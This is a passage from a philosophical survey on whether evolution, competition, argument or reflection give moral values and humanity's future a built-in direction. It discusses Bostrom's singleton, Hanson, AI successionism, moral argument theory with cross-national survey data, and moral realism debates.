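Bostrom doubts that jokes and music would survive just because they show off the mind behind them, as a peacock's tail shows off its health. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying and so might not need displays for that purpose. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly might also make displays pointless, much as a lender would rather see your bank statements than your watch. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

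Life in rich countries is nothing like this, but Bostrom thinks that is because human nature is out of evolutionary equilibrium: our desires no longer match what selection favors. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to keep them reproducing before contraception. If technology and society stopped changing, selection would probably produce people who wanted descendants for their own sake or who hated birth control. The Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects birth control, have averaged about nine children per woman.

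Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Children take years to grow up, which limits how fast a human population can expand, but a population of uploads could double in days. Even if settlers spread through space in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of the time elapsed, and a population that kept doubling at regular intervals would eventually outgrow them. Income per head would then fall to subsistence level, and a mind that spent its time on poetry could not pay for its own upkeep.

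### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Minds that value consciousness and pleasure could try to stop ruthless competitors from arising. But some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and there is no decent way to get rid of them. Preventing new ones might require a society that bans experiments and never changes. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits selection favours. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete minds, so that a being with some joy in its life could still make a living.

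He doubts that a free market would do this. Millions of people may want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each leaves it to the others. Stronger competitors may also steal what they cannot buy.

A single country would fail too, because it would have to pay for subsidies and its rivals would not. Selection would then operate between countries, and those that cared only about output would outgrow the rest or frighten them into dropping the policy first. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no rivals, could control evolution, though it could leave most of life alone.

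The conclusion depends on evolution heading somewhere bad by default, which Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve. He also warns that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. His argument therefore doesn't show that anyone should build one now, though it does show why faith in evolution is a poor reason to ignore the question.

### When nobody chooses

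In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether that direction is bad. His example is farming. A given piece of land could feed more farmers than foragers, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. Over thousands of years, nearly all foragers died, moved away or took up farming. Yet the early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

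Competition of this kind is a better candidate for a built-in direction than anything Hegel proposed. It led very different peoples to the same way of life, and would have done so no matter who their chiefs were.

Modern countries seem to have more freedom to keep uncompetitive practices. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them less competitive, and they have survived. But he suspects this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes too quickly for selection to find the practices best suited to any one stage of it. If technology eventually stops advancing, selection will have time to find them.

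Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- States or other groups could agree to avoid such practices without a common ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were in this position until farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

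If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi gives no numbers. If the three probabilities were 60, 70 and 50 percent, the minimum would be 21 percent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to control competition, or might collapse after a million years with most of the future still to come. It could also be lower, because humanity might die out or lose control to AI first. A 20 percent chance of that would reduce the 21 percent to about 17.

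The multiplication does not by itself show that the danger is large. Someone who gives each safeguard an 80 percent chance of appearing if the earlier ones fail gets a minimum risk of only 0.8 percent, so moderate optimism about each is enough to make the danger look small. But that optimism is harder to justify than it may seem, because whatever prevented a world government, such as deep mistrust between states, would probably hinder treaties too. This minimum also holds only if unchecked competition would lead somewhere unwanted. If competition rewarded what people want, the result could be welcome even without any of the three safeguards.

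### The case for leaving competition alone

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, agrees with much of Bostrom's forecast but rejects his remedy. He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants, and he calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He sees no way to avoid this except stopping evolution, which would require a strong government over all of civilisation, and he does not think that would be worth it.

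Such a government might not even escape selection. Hanson points out that if a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, the people best at influencing it would leave the most descendants. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's subsidies, which would reward whoever was best at qualifying for them or at getting the rules rewritten.

In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson also asks whether a world government might decay as other large systems do, with no younger rival to replace it. Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually throw them away and start again. Legal codes grow more complex and harder to change, and old firms grow more slowly than young ones. Industries with many competing firms tend to keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less. Hanson asks whether a very simple government could avoid the problem.

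Hanson's *Our Big Oops* argues that cultural evolution is already going wrong. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one of them adopted ruinous customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then most have merged into national cultures and then into a single worldwide elite culture. Cultures now rarely die, and activists change their norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival. Because cultures vary less, face weaker selection and change faster, Hanson expects shared norms to move away from whatever keeps a society going, a process he calls cultural drift.

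Low fertility is his clearest example. Small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling every 20 years. A group of 400,000 that kept doubling at that rate for three centuries would grow to about 13 billion, while most other populations shrank.

Hanson admits that the remedies are unattractive. Breaking the world into many isolated cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would have what he calls "obviously severe costs". In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, Hanson (2026) proposes letting capitalism run most things, because he considers it the strongest adaptive force we have. For example, investors might pay parents to raise profitable children. He opposes a world government that would protect humanity's shared values from competition, because he thinks those values are changing fast and so are less precious than supporters of such a government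 assume.

Hanson is right that even an admirable value will disappear if the people who hold it leave no successors. But this gives us little reason to like whatever replaces it. The old peasant cultures survived war and famine, yet few people who could choose would want to live in one. In his later *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson argues that creatures who need allies have to show what they hold sacred, so evolved values may be closer to present human ones than he had thought.

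Bostrom's remedy would also fail if no singleton could last. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay by the magazine's editor-at-large, Wolf Tivy, argues that minds and states stay united only while they pursue a practical aim against outside resistance. A power that ruled the world would have no enemy to unite against. Its armies, cities and agencies would compete and sometimes fight, and in war each would drop any values that did not help it win. Its ideals would also go out of date as it changed the world, which Tivy thinks has happened to the American ideal of liberty. He adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results seem to rule out any system that can fully predict its own behaviour, and that researchers have failed to design a provably stable artificial agent.

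The mathematics shows less than Tivy suggests. These theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, but an institution can last without a proof that it will. Bostrom's singleton can also contain quarrelling factions, as long as none of them can overthrow the constitution. Even a singleton that fell apart after 10,000 years would have had time to do harm. Tivy's point about factions still weakens Bostrom's case, because competition inside a singleton could erode the values it was meant to protect.

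### Welcoming the successors

Some people would be glad to see AI take humanity's place, a view known as AI successionism. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (a way of training machines by reward), defended it in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that no government or consensus runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He concludes that AIs, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us. He sees this succession as one of the great stages of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life. In *The future of AI*, he says we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

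Sutton's argument starts from the premise that there is no singleton, meaning a single authority that can make decisions for the whole world. If governments learned to coordinate, his conclusion would no longer follow, so it is less inevitable than he says. Even if the outcome were inevitable, that would not be a reason to be proud of it, just as the inevitability of aging is not a reason to be proud of getting old.

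Patel accepted the four steps but replied that they allow for many futures, some of them terrible. He said that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though they would be our own descendants. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. He also said that any change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the change being inevitable, because people can't volunteer for something they can't refuse.

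Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, makes a moral argument that does not rely on inevitability. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he told an audience in New York that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine.

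Bostrom could accept part of this, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. But Faggella's argument requires successors who are conscious and whose lives go well, and competition rewards machines for getting work done whether or not they feel anything. Anyone persuaded by the argument therefore has a strong reason to want control over which machines take over.

### Whether the fit are the good

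People have long tried to draw moral conclusions from evolution. Philosophers call this prescriptive evolutionary ethics, a term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. In its simplest form, the argument is that whatever survives is good because it has proved itself fit. Bostrom's counterexample is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

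Fitness also depends on circumstances. If survival made an institution good, slavery would have been good until the abolitionists began to win. Assadi treats fitness and desirability as different properties and thinks it would be strange to assume they always go together.

Moral behaviour and competitive success might still often go together. People who keep their promises find partners more easily, and a society whose members rarely kill one another can support more trade. But the same cooperation also helps armies fight better. In Hanson's account, early norms against violence and bragging let our ancestors live in larger groups, and selection then favoured people who pretended to follow the norms while plotting with their allies. Later, farming societies developed religions that supported their wars.

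Evolution made us and everything we value, so Tivy suggests that if those things are good, the process may be good too, with war and death as part of how it works. But bad processes sometimes have good products. A famine, for example, may leave the survivors more generous. The yardstick problem also applies, because evolution would tend to make any creature approve of whatever had helped its ancestors. We would therefore feel much the same approval whether or not the process was good. Tivy calls the question theological and says answering it takes a leap of faith.

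Moral ideas also compete, and they can spread around the world without being right. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) describes cultural evolution as a search through possible ideas, in which people remix what they have heard and the versions that relieve some mental discomfort tend to spread. On this account, successionism could become popular because it comforts people who expect AI to replace them. The belief that humanity will always stay in charge might also become popular because it is comforting, so this doesn't refute either view.

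## What surveys show about the direction of moral opinion

Polls show that Americans have become more liberal about gay rights, gender roles, sex and marijuana since the 1970s, and that opinion has changed in similar ways in many other countries. A group of researchers in Sweden thinks ordinary argument explains the trend. If they are right, opinion on these questions has something close to a built-in direction.

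### How argument could tilt opinion

Their explanation, moral argument theory, divides moral arguments into two kinds. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, as when someone says an act is cruel or denies people their rights. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its standards, as when someone says an act betrays the country, defies tradition or is disgusting. When psychologists ask people what matters in judging right and wrong, both liberals and conservatives care about harm and fairness. Conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity almost as much, while liberals care about them much less.

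On many issues, one side can make better use of arguments that appeal to everyone, which the researchers call an "argument advantage". Supporters of gay marriage have this advantage because they usually talk about fairness and liberty, while opponents usually talk about purity and authority. Liberals find the supporters more persuasive, so they gradually come to support gay marriage. Conservatives find both sides equally persuasive and adopt whichever opinion they hear defended more often. As liberals change their minds, conservatives hear more people defend gay marriage and start to change their minds too.

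Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, describe this process with a model that has two types of people. "Liberals" respond only to arguments about individuals and "conservatives" respond to both kinds. Two equations give the change, from one step to the next, in the share of each type who hold the favoured opinion (the one with the argument advantage):

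lₜ₊₁ − lₜ = d[s(1 − lₜ)mₜ − (1 − a)slₜ(1 − mₜ)]

cₜ₊₁ − cₜ = d[s(1 − cₜ)mₜ − scₜ(1 − mₜ)] = dsq(lₜ − cₜ)

The symbols mean:

- lₜ and cₜ are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion at step t.
- q is the proportion of liberals in the population.
- mₜ is short for qlₜ + (1 − q)cₜ, the share of the whole population who hold the favoured opinion.
- d is the chance that a person hears an argument for someone else's opinion during one step.
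- s is the chance that a persuasive argument for a different opinion changes the person's mind.
- a is the size of the argument advantage, from just above 0 up to 1. It makes liberals less likely to abandon the favoured opinion.

In each equation, the first term inside the brackets counts people who switch to the favoured opinion, and the second counts people who leave it.

Suppose half the population is liberal (q = 0.5), d is 0.2, and s and a are both 0.5. Each group starts evenly split. Out of 10,000 liberals, 5,000 lack the favoured opinion. Of these, 1,000 hear an argument, 500 of them from someone who holds the favoured opinion, and 250 switch. Another 500 liberals who hold the favoured opinion hear an argument against it, but only 125 of them switch. The favoured opinion gains 125 liberals, or 1.25 percentage points. Among 10,000 conservatives, 250 switch each way, so their overall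 split stays the same.

At the second step, conservatives are slightly more likely to meet a supporter than an opponent, because some liberals have switched. The first four steps look like this:

| Step | Liberals | Conservatives | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 53.6% | 50.2% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 50.4% | 52.5% |

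If the process ran long enough, everyone would end up with the favoured opinion, even if only 5 percent held it at the start. This would not happen if nobody held it, since somebody has to make the argument first. In this model a reformer like Benjamin Lay could decide when a change begins but not where it ends, which is closer to Plant's view of abolition than to MacAskill's.

### Tests in the United States

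To measure an argument advantage, the researchers show people a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ask which ones support each side of an issue. If 60 percent think an argument supports one opinion and 10 percent think it supports the opposite, the argument scores 0.5 for the first opinion. An opinion's advantage is its average score across all the arguments about individuals. People on opposite sides of an issue give nearly the same answers.

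The group compared these scores with 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that the scores explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity explained little. The scores fit the polling data well, but the data covered changes that had already happened.

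Forecasts are a harder test. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) predicted how 102 opinions would change, before the next results of the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, came out. The pandemic delayed that round to 2021 and forced pollsters to switch from in-person interviews to an online survey, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 percent. The round included 60 of the 102 opinions. The direction of change predicted from the argument scores was right for 68 percent of those 60, compared with 60 percent when extending past trends and the 50 percent that would be expected from guessing.

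The forecasts did less well at predicting the size of the changes. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. Extending past trends worked just as well as using the argument scores.

The researchers then removed 14 questions about police violence, the treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who want a military takeover. They suspected that the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had suddenly shifted opinion on these subjects. On the remaining questions, the argument forecasts got the direction right 76 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for forecasts from past trends, and had smaller errors. This is weaker evidence than the original test, because the researchers removed the questions after seeing the results. Many of the remaining questions also overlap, so they are not dozens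 of independent tests. The forecasts run to 2030, so later surveys can test them again.

Jansson and Strimling also tested whether the two kinds of argument persuade the people they are supposed to. They asked Americans to rate nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100, twice, about a week apart. Before the second rating, one group read a short argument about harm or fairness for each position, another read one about loyalty, authority or purity, and a third read nothing. On banning pornography, for example, the first group read that the business exploits women, and the second read that pornography is indecent and sinful.

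The analysis covered the 375 people who passed the attention checks. Both liberals and conservatives moved about 9 points toward the positions after reading arguments about harm and fairness, compared with people who read nothing. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives by 8 points and had no clear effect on liberals. Strimling says in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that "there is a built-in moral tilt in the debate".

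This tilt need not always favor liberals. In the theory, it favors whichever side has more arguments about harm or fairness, and the researchers wrote such an argument for each of the nine positions, including banning pornography and protecting the military budget. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because people gave their second rating right after reading and read nothing from the other side. Earlier experiments on the same question had mixed results.

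### A test in 94 societies

The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues applied the theory beyond the United States. It used 33 questions that international surveys had repeated since the 1980s. Together the questions covered 94 societies, though no single question covered all of them. To measure the argument advantages, the researchers asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate the arguments. The two countries' ratings agreed almost perfectly.

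The researchers registered their main test in advance, which made it harder to adjust the method to get a better result. The test covered 25 of the questions, from two separate surveys. The correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.87 in one survey and 0.54 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.83. Across all 33 questions and all the available data, the correlation was 0.63. Opinion tended to move away from positions that had the advantage in loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of −0.65).

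Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage and rose fastest. The odds of acceptance (the number of people who accept it divided by the number who don't) grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country would rise from 20 percent to about 32 percent in ten years.

The theory predicted well where one side had a clear advantage. Opinion moved toward the favoured side on 15 of the 19 questions where one side had an advantage of at least 0.2, but clearly did so on only four of the other 14. Twelve of the 15 correct predictions concern sex, marriage, reproduction or gender, so the study gives much better evidence of a direction in those areas than in morality as a whole.

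Two of the theory's failures are striking. Arguments about individuals strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration made people worry about its social and economic effects, which their theory leaves out. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although most people can easily see that the children are harmed.

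American opinion on economic questions has not moved in a common direction either. Baldassarri and Park found in *Was there a culture war?* that about 32 percent of Americans thought the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living in both 1972 and 2016. Support rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. The two parties moved the same way only on moral issues such as gay rights.

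### Prosperity and values

An older theory attributes changes in values mainly to prosperity. In *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, the political scientist Inglehart (2007) argued that people who grow up unsure of surviving put economic and physical security first, while those who grow up taking survival for granted care more about autonomy, self-expression and the quality of life. In his account, societies change as secure generations replace insecure ones. He supported this by comparing older people with younger ones, rich countries with poor ones, and surveys taken decades apart.

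Inglehart and Christian Welzel did not think economic growth always leads to good outcomes. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, they wrote that the industrial phase of modernization made fascism and communism possible as well as democracy. They expected the demand for democracy to grow later, as economies moved beyond industry. In Devex's *How Development Leads to Democracy*, they added that modernization makes democracy more probable but not automatic, and that modernizing is not the same as becoming Western.

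The two theories could both be partly right, but they imply different outcomes for a long depression. If Inglehart is right, a generation that grew up in hardship should care less about self-expression, and the trend could reverse, whereas under moral argument theory it should continue as long as people keep talking to one another. Jansson and Strimling think American opinion has changed too fast for generational replacement to explain it, because many individuals, including conservatives, have changed their minds.

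### Countries have grown further apart

Results from the World Values Survey, an international poll that began in 1981, suggest that countries have become less alike in their values. We might expect the opposite if prosperity or argument pushed every country toward the same values. An analysis of answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 found that national averages had moved further apart on 27 of 40 values. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reports that the variation between countries grew by 28 percent across all 40. The survey added countries over time, which could have exaggerated the change, but the divergence remains when the comparison includes only countries that took part in the same rounds.

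Opinion in Australia and Pakistan, for example, has diverged on both obedience and divorce. Between the survey's first and latest rounds in each country, the share of people who said obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. The average rating of divorce, on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia but only from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan.

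Views on divorce moved in the same direction in both countries but diverged because they moved much faster in Australia, while views on obedience diverged because they moved in opposite directions.

Divergence of the first kind is compatible with a shared direction, and could even be temporary. Imagine two countries where 10 percent of people accept divorce, so the odds of acceptance are 1 to 9. In the fast country the odds triple every ten years, and in the slow one every twenty. The shares change like this:

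| Years | Fast country | Slow country | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 40 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| 60 | 99% | 75% | 24 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

A survey covering only the first forty years would show moral opinion in the two countries steadily diverging, even though both were moving toward the same views.

Something like this seems to have happened between American political parties. Baldassarri and Park found that Democrats adopted liberal views on moral issues first and Republicans followed more slowly, so the gap between them grew and later, on some issues, shrank. Anyone who looked only at the early years could easily have thought the parties were moving in opposite directions. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) showed that moral argument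 theory predicts this pattern, and American polls on 55 moral issues generally confirmed the predictions.

The international data partly fit the same explanation. Countries diverged most in their attitudes to homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and childhood obedience. The 94-society study also covered the first six, and worldwide acceptance of each rose. If countries move in the same direction at different speeds, they will often grow apart on the issues that change fastest.

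Moral argument theory also gives a reason for the different speeds, since opinion should change faster where more people are liberal in the model's sense. Strimling and colleagues found this pattern across the 48 societies for which they had a measure of liberalness, but the evidence for it was fairly weak.

But different speeds of change cannot explain Pakistan's growing support for obedience, which is a move in the opposite direction. The averages for Asia and Africa hardly changed on the seven values, while those for Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more liberal. A country whose values aren't changing might be at the very start of a slow move toward liberal values, or it might not be heading toward them at all.

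The worldwide average also doesn't show whether every region is changing in the same direction. To check that different societies were changing in similar ways, Strimling and colleagues repeatedly split them at random into two halves and compared the halves. The correlation was always strong, between 0.57 and 0.95. But each half would usually contain both Western and non-Western countries, so the halves could look alike even if one region was moving the other way.

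The timing is also ambiguous. Among 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values diverged between the first two decades, but the gap between countries did not change significantly between the last two. The gap may be near its peak and about to shrink, or the countries may have settled into lasting differences. Neighbouring countries have meanwhile become more alike, which could mean that values are moving toward different endpoints in different regions.

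Talhelm, a behavioural scientist, thinks modernization sometimes moves cultures with different values further apart, because it gives people the resources to live by the values they already had. In Hong Kong, for example, the share of people who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 percent in about twenty years. In Canada, where income per person grew by a similar amount, the share fell slightly. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality rose in both places, but faster in Canada.

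Inglehart thought economic development would push societies in a common direction without necessarily making them more alike. Talhelm does not claim that his own model always applies. He expects modernization to have similar effects everywhere on things that depend directly on money, such as divorce or living alone, and more varied effects on values.

### Education and the West

Education is another possible cause of a shared direction. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes research by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna using data from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. They found that in 70 percent of the countries, people with more education were significantly closer in their values to Americans than people with less. In Russia, for example, people with little schooling had values very unlike those of Americans, but the gap was much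 smaller among university graduates. Higher education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India.

Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. If he is right, educated people in Nairobi and São Paulo may agree partly because they attended similar schools. Agreement that spread from one source, as with the worldwide ban on slavery, is weaker evidence of a built-in direction than agreement reached independently.

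Other explanations are possible. Students may hear more arguments, which would support moral argument theory, or people who already have Western values may stay in education longer. Comparing more and less educated people is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

White and Muthukrishna did not find the same link with income or social status, which counts against simple versions of modernization theory. This result is less of a problem for Inglehart, who focused on how secure people felt while growing up. Current income may not reflect that, since two lawyers with the same salary may have had very different childhoods, one poor and one rich.

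The study is harder to reconcile with the growing differences between countries. Talhelm points out that education levels in poorer countries have been catching up with those in the West. If schooling makes people more Western, national values should have moved closer together. Western values may have changed too quickly for the spread of schooling to close the gap, or governments and religious movements may have pushed people away from Western values, but the surveys don't show which.

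### Whether the drift would last, and whether it is progress

The surveys cover only about half a century, and the researchers collected the argument ratings after most of the changes in opinion had happened. They assume that the arguments on each side stay much the same over time, but this may be wrong. If most Americans in 1972 thought that gay rights would harm children, harm arguments might have favoured opponents of gay rights at the time, and people might have begun to see the issue as one of fairness only as they became more tolerant. Younger and older people rate the arguments almost identically, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all answered after the debate had changed.

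The model also assumes the imbalance that makes opinion drift. It includes liberals, who respond only to arguments about individuals, but nobody who responds only to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. If we added such a group, equal in size to the liberals and equally inclined to the other side, the two groups would cancel out, and overall opinion would not start to move from an even split. Surveys give evidence for the imbalance, since in every society with data, people relied more on harm and fairness, on average, than on loyalty, authority and purity. But this could change if a society raised its children differently.

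People also have to hear the arguments for their opinions to shift. The registered test left out societies that strongly restrict freedom of speech and information. A government that silenced one side of a debate could slow or stop the drift in its country, so even if arguments do move opinion in one direction, it may still matter who is in power.

None of this shows that opinion is moving toward what is right. In the model, an opinion spreads because its supporters' arguments appeal to more people, whether or not those arguments are sound. A moral realist could say that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness because these really are what matters most, while an antirealist could say that humans happen to share these concerns. Both would expect the same survey results, and because of the yardstick problem, we cannot use our approval of the trend to decide between them. The surveys also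 don't measure what people would think after long and careful reflection, since most respondents answer on the spot.

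## Whether people would agree after enough reflection

Several philosophers have expected that people who now disagree about morality would agree if they reflected for long enough, and one of them thinks this process is already well under way.

### Moral truth as an explanation of history

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, compares the spread of liberal values to the growth of science. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. Early societies disagreed about nature. One ancient Egyptian account made the Earth the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois said a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree about how the Earth formed because humans have some ability to discover such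 facts. Huemer sees a similar movement in morality from scattered errors toward agreement, and infers that we also have some ability to discover moral truths.

In Huemer's account, moral progress happens in small steps, so nobody needs to see the whole truth. In each generation, a few people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours notice an error, usually one they can correct without departing far from what their society already thinks. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, because he thought nobody could trust their promises. Once people had accepted this limited toleration, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and because thoughtful people are more likely to become writers, professors and leaders.

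Huemer also argues that the rival explanations fail. Genetic change is too slow to explain the end of American racial segregation in the 1960s. Culture can change that fast, but he finds it too great a coincidence that attitudes to war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonies all moved in the same liberal direction. If each change were a separate coin toss, the chance of all nine going that way would be 1 in 512.

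The nine attitudes did not change independently, though. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, points out that opponents of slavery were often fighting racism as well, that the end of empires helped to spread democracy, and that campaigners for women and for Black Americans both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another. They negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations and adopted it in 1948, when the Second World War was a recent memory. If one cause moved all nine attitudes, their agreement is no more surprising than the result of a single coin toss.

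In his account of reformers, Huemer also trusts clever people too much. In the early twentieth century, many professors, writers and politicians campaigned for eugenics, including the forced sterilisation of people they considered unfit. Eugenics had the kind of support Huemer expects good reforms to have.

### Consistency, and three theories that might be one

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a more direct role. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes his view that moral concern has widened from the family and tribe to the nation and then to humanity, and should also extend to most animals and to future generations. Simple reasoning supports each step. For example, if I already think we should respect the interests of people in my tribe, and I can find no morally relevant difference between them and outsiders, then I should respect the interests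 of outsiders too. Anyone able to reason could follow this argument, whatever their upbringing.

Huemer objects that the middle step is not a truth of logic. A man who thinks kinship matters morally isn't contradicting himself when he favours his cousins. Huemer concludes that people who take the step have glimpsed a moral truth. Hopster thinks a wish to be consistent, combined with lessons from history, explains the step just as well, but he admits that consistency can also shrink the circle of concern. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Victor Kumar, a dog owner eats factory-farmed meat but condemns dog fighting. When a friend asks what the difference is, the owner can give up the meat or stop condemning dog fighting. Most of us expect him to give up the meat, but only because we assume he cares about dogs.

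Derek Parfit believed that some things matter whether or not anyone wants them, and, according to The New York Review of Books, he especially wanted to show that this must be so. Lasting disagreement among careful thinkers would have been evidence against this view. He hoped that people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs.

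Parfit's main evidence came from three traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under rule consequentialism, they should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) maintains that Kant's and Scanlon's formulas need revision and that the revised versions both support rule consequentialism. He called the combination the Triple Theory.

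The critic Simon Kirchin asked whether we should be content to throw out so much of what made the three theories distinctive. *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* describes Parfit's result as a case of several moral theories fitting the same verdicts, as rival scientific theories can fit the same data. People could then agree about what to do but disagree about why, and they might disagree about what to do in a situation nobody had considered. They can also disagree about which results count as the "best results". Two rule consequentialists, one who values only pleasure and one who also values knowledge, could agree on every rule about theft and murder but want very different futures.

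### What evolution gave us to reflect with

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks where the values we use in reflection came from. Natural selection gave our ancestors strong inclinations to protect their children, return favours and punish those who harmed them. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved like social insects, we might value our own lives only for their use to the colony. Street argues that in either case our considered moral views would differ in roughly corresponding ways.

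This leaves a moral realist with two options. One is to say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, in which case only luck could have made our values match it. Reflection would not fix this, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection influenced them all. The other is to say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street replies that there is a simpler explanation. An ancestor who miscounted lions got eaten because there really was another lion, but an ancestor who felt she ought to feed her children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct.

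Realists have several replies to Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that selection tracked moral truth all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one of Street's options if a particular claim about value is true, and the other if it is false. Huemer uses the evolutionary argument to support his own view. He argues that selection explains why people favour their own kin and tribe, which discredits those attitudes, while a belief in human equality goes against them and looks more like the product of thought. This is a fair reply to the claim that evolution explains all of morality, but Street doesn't make that claim. Her doubt about reflection remains, because the thinking that led people to equality also had to start from some values.

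If she is right, we have more reason to expect human beings to agree, because people who share ancestors may reach the same conclusions. But their agreement wouldn't show that the conclusions are true, or that an alien or an AI would reach them.

Other writers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from evolution. Because early human groups competed with one another, they argue, people may have evolved to cooperate with insiders and exclude everyone else, in which case a morality that includes everyone goes against human nature. Buchanan and Powell reply that if this were the full explanation, the abolition of slavery and the movements for human and animal rights could not have happened. According to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell think human moral psychology is flexible enough to include outsiders in favourable environments, such as those of some modern societies.

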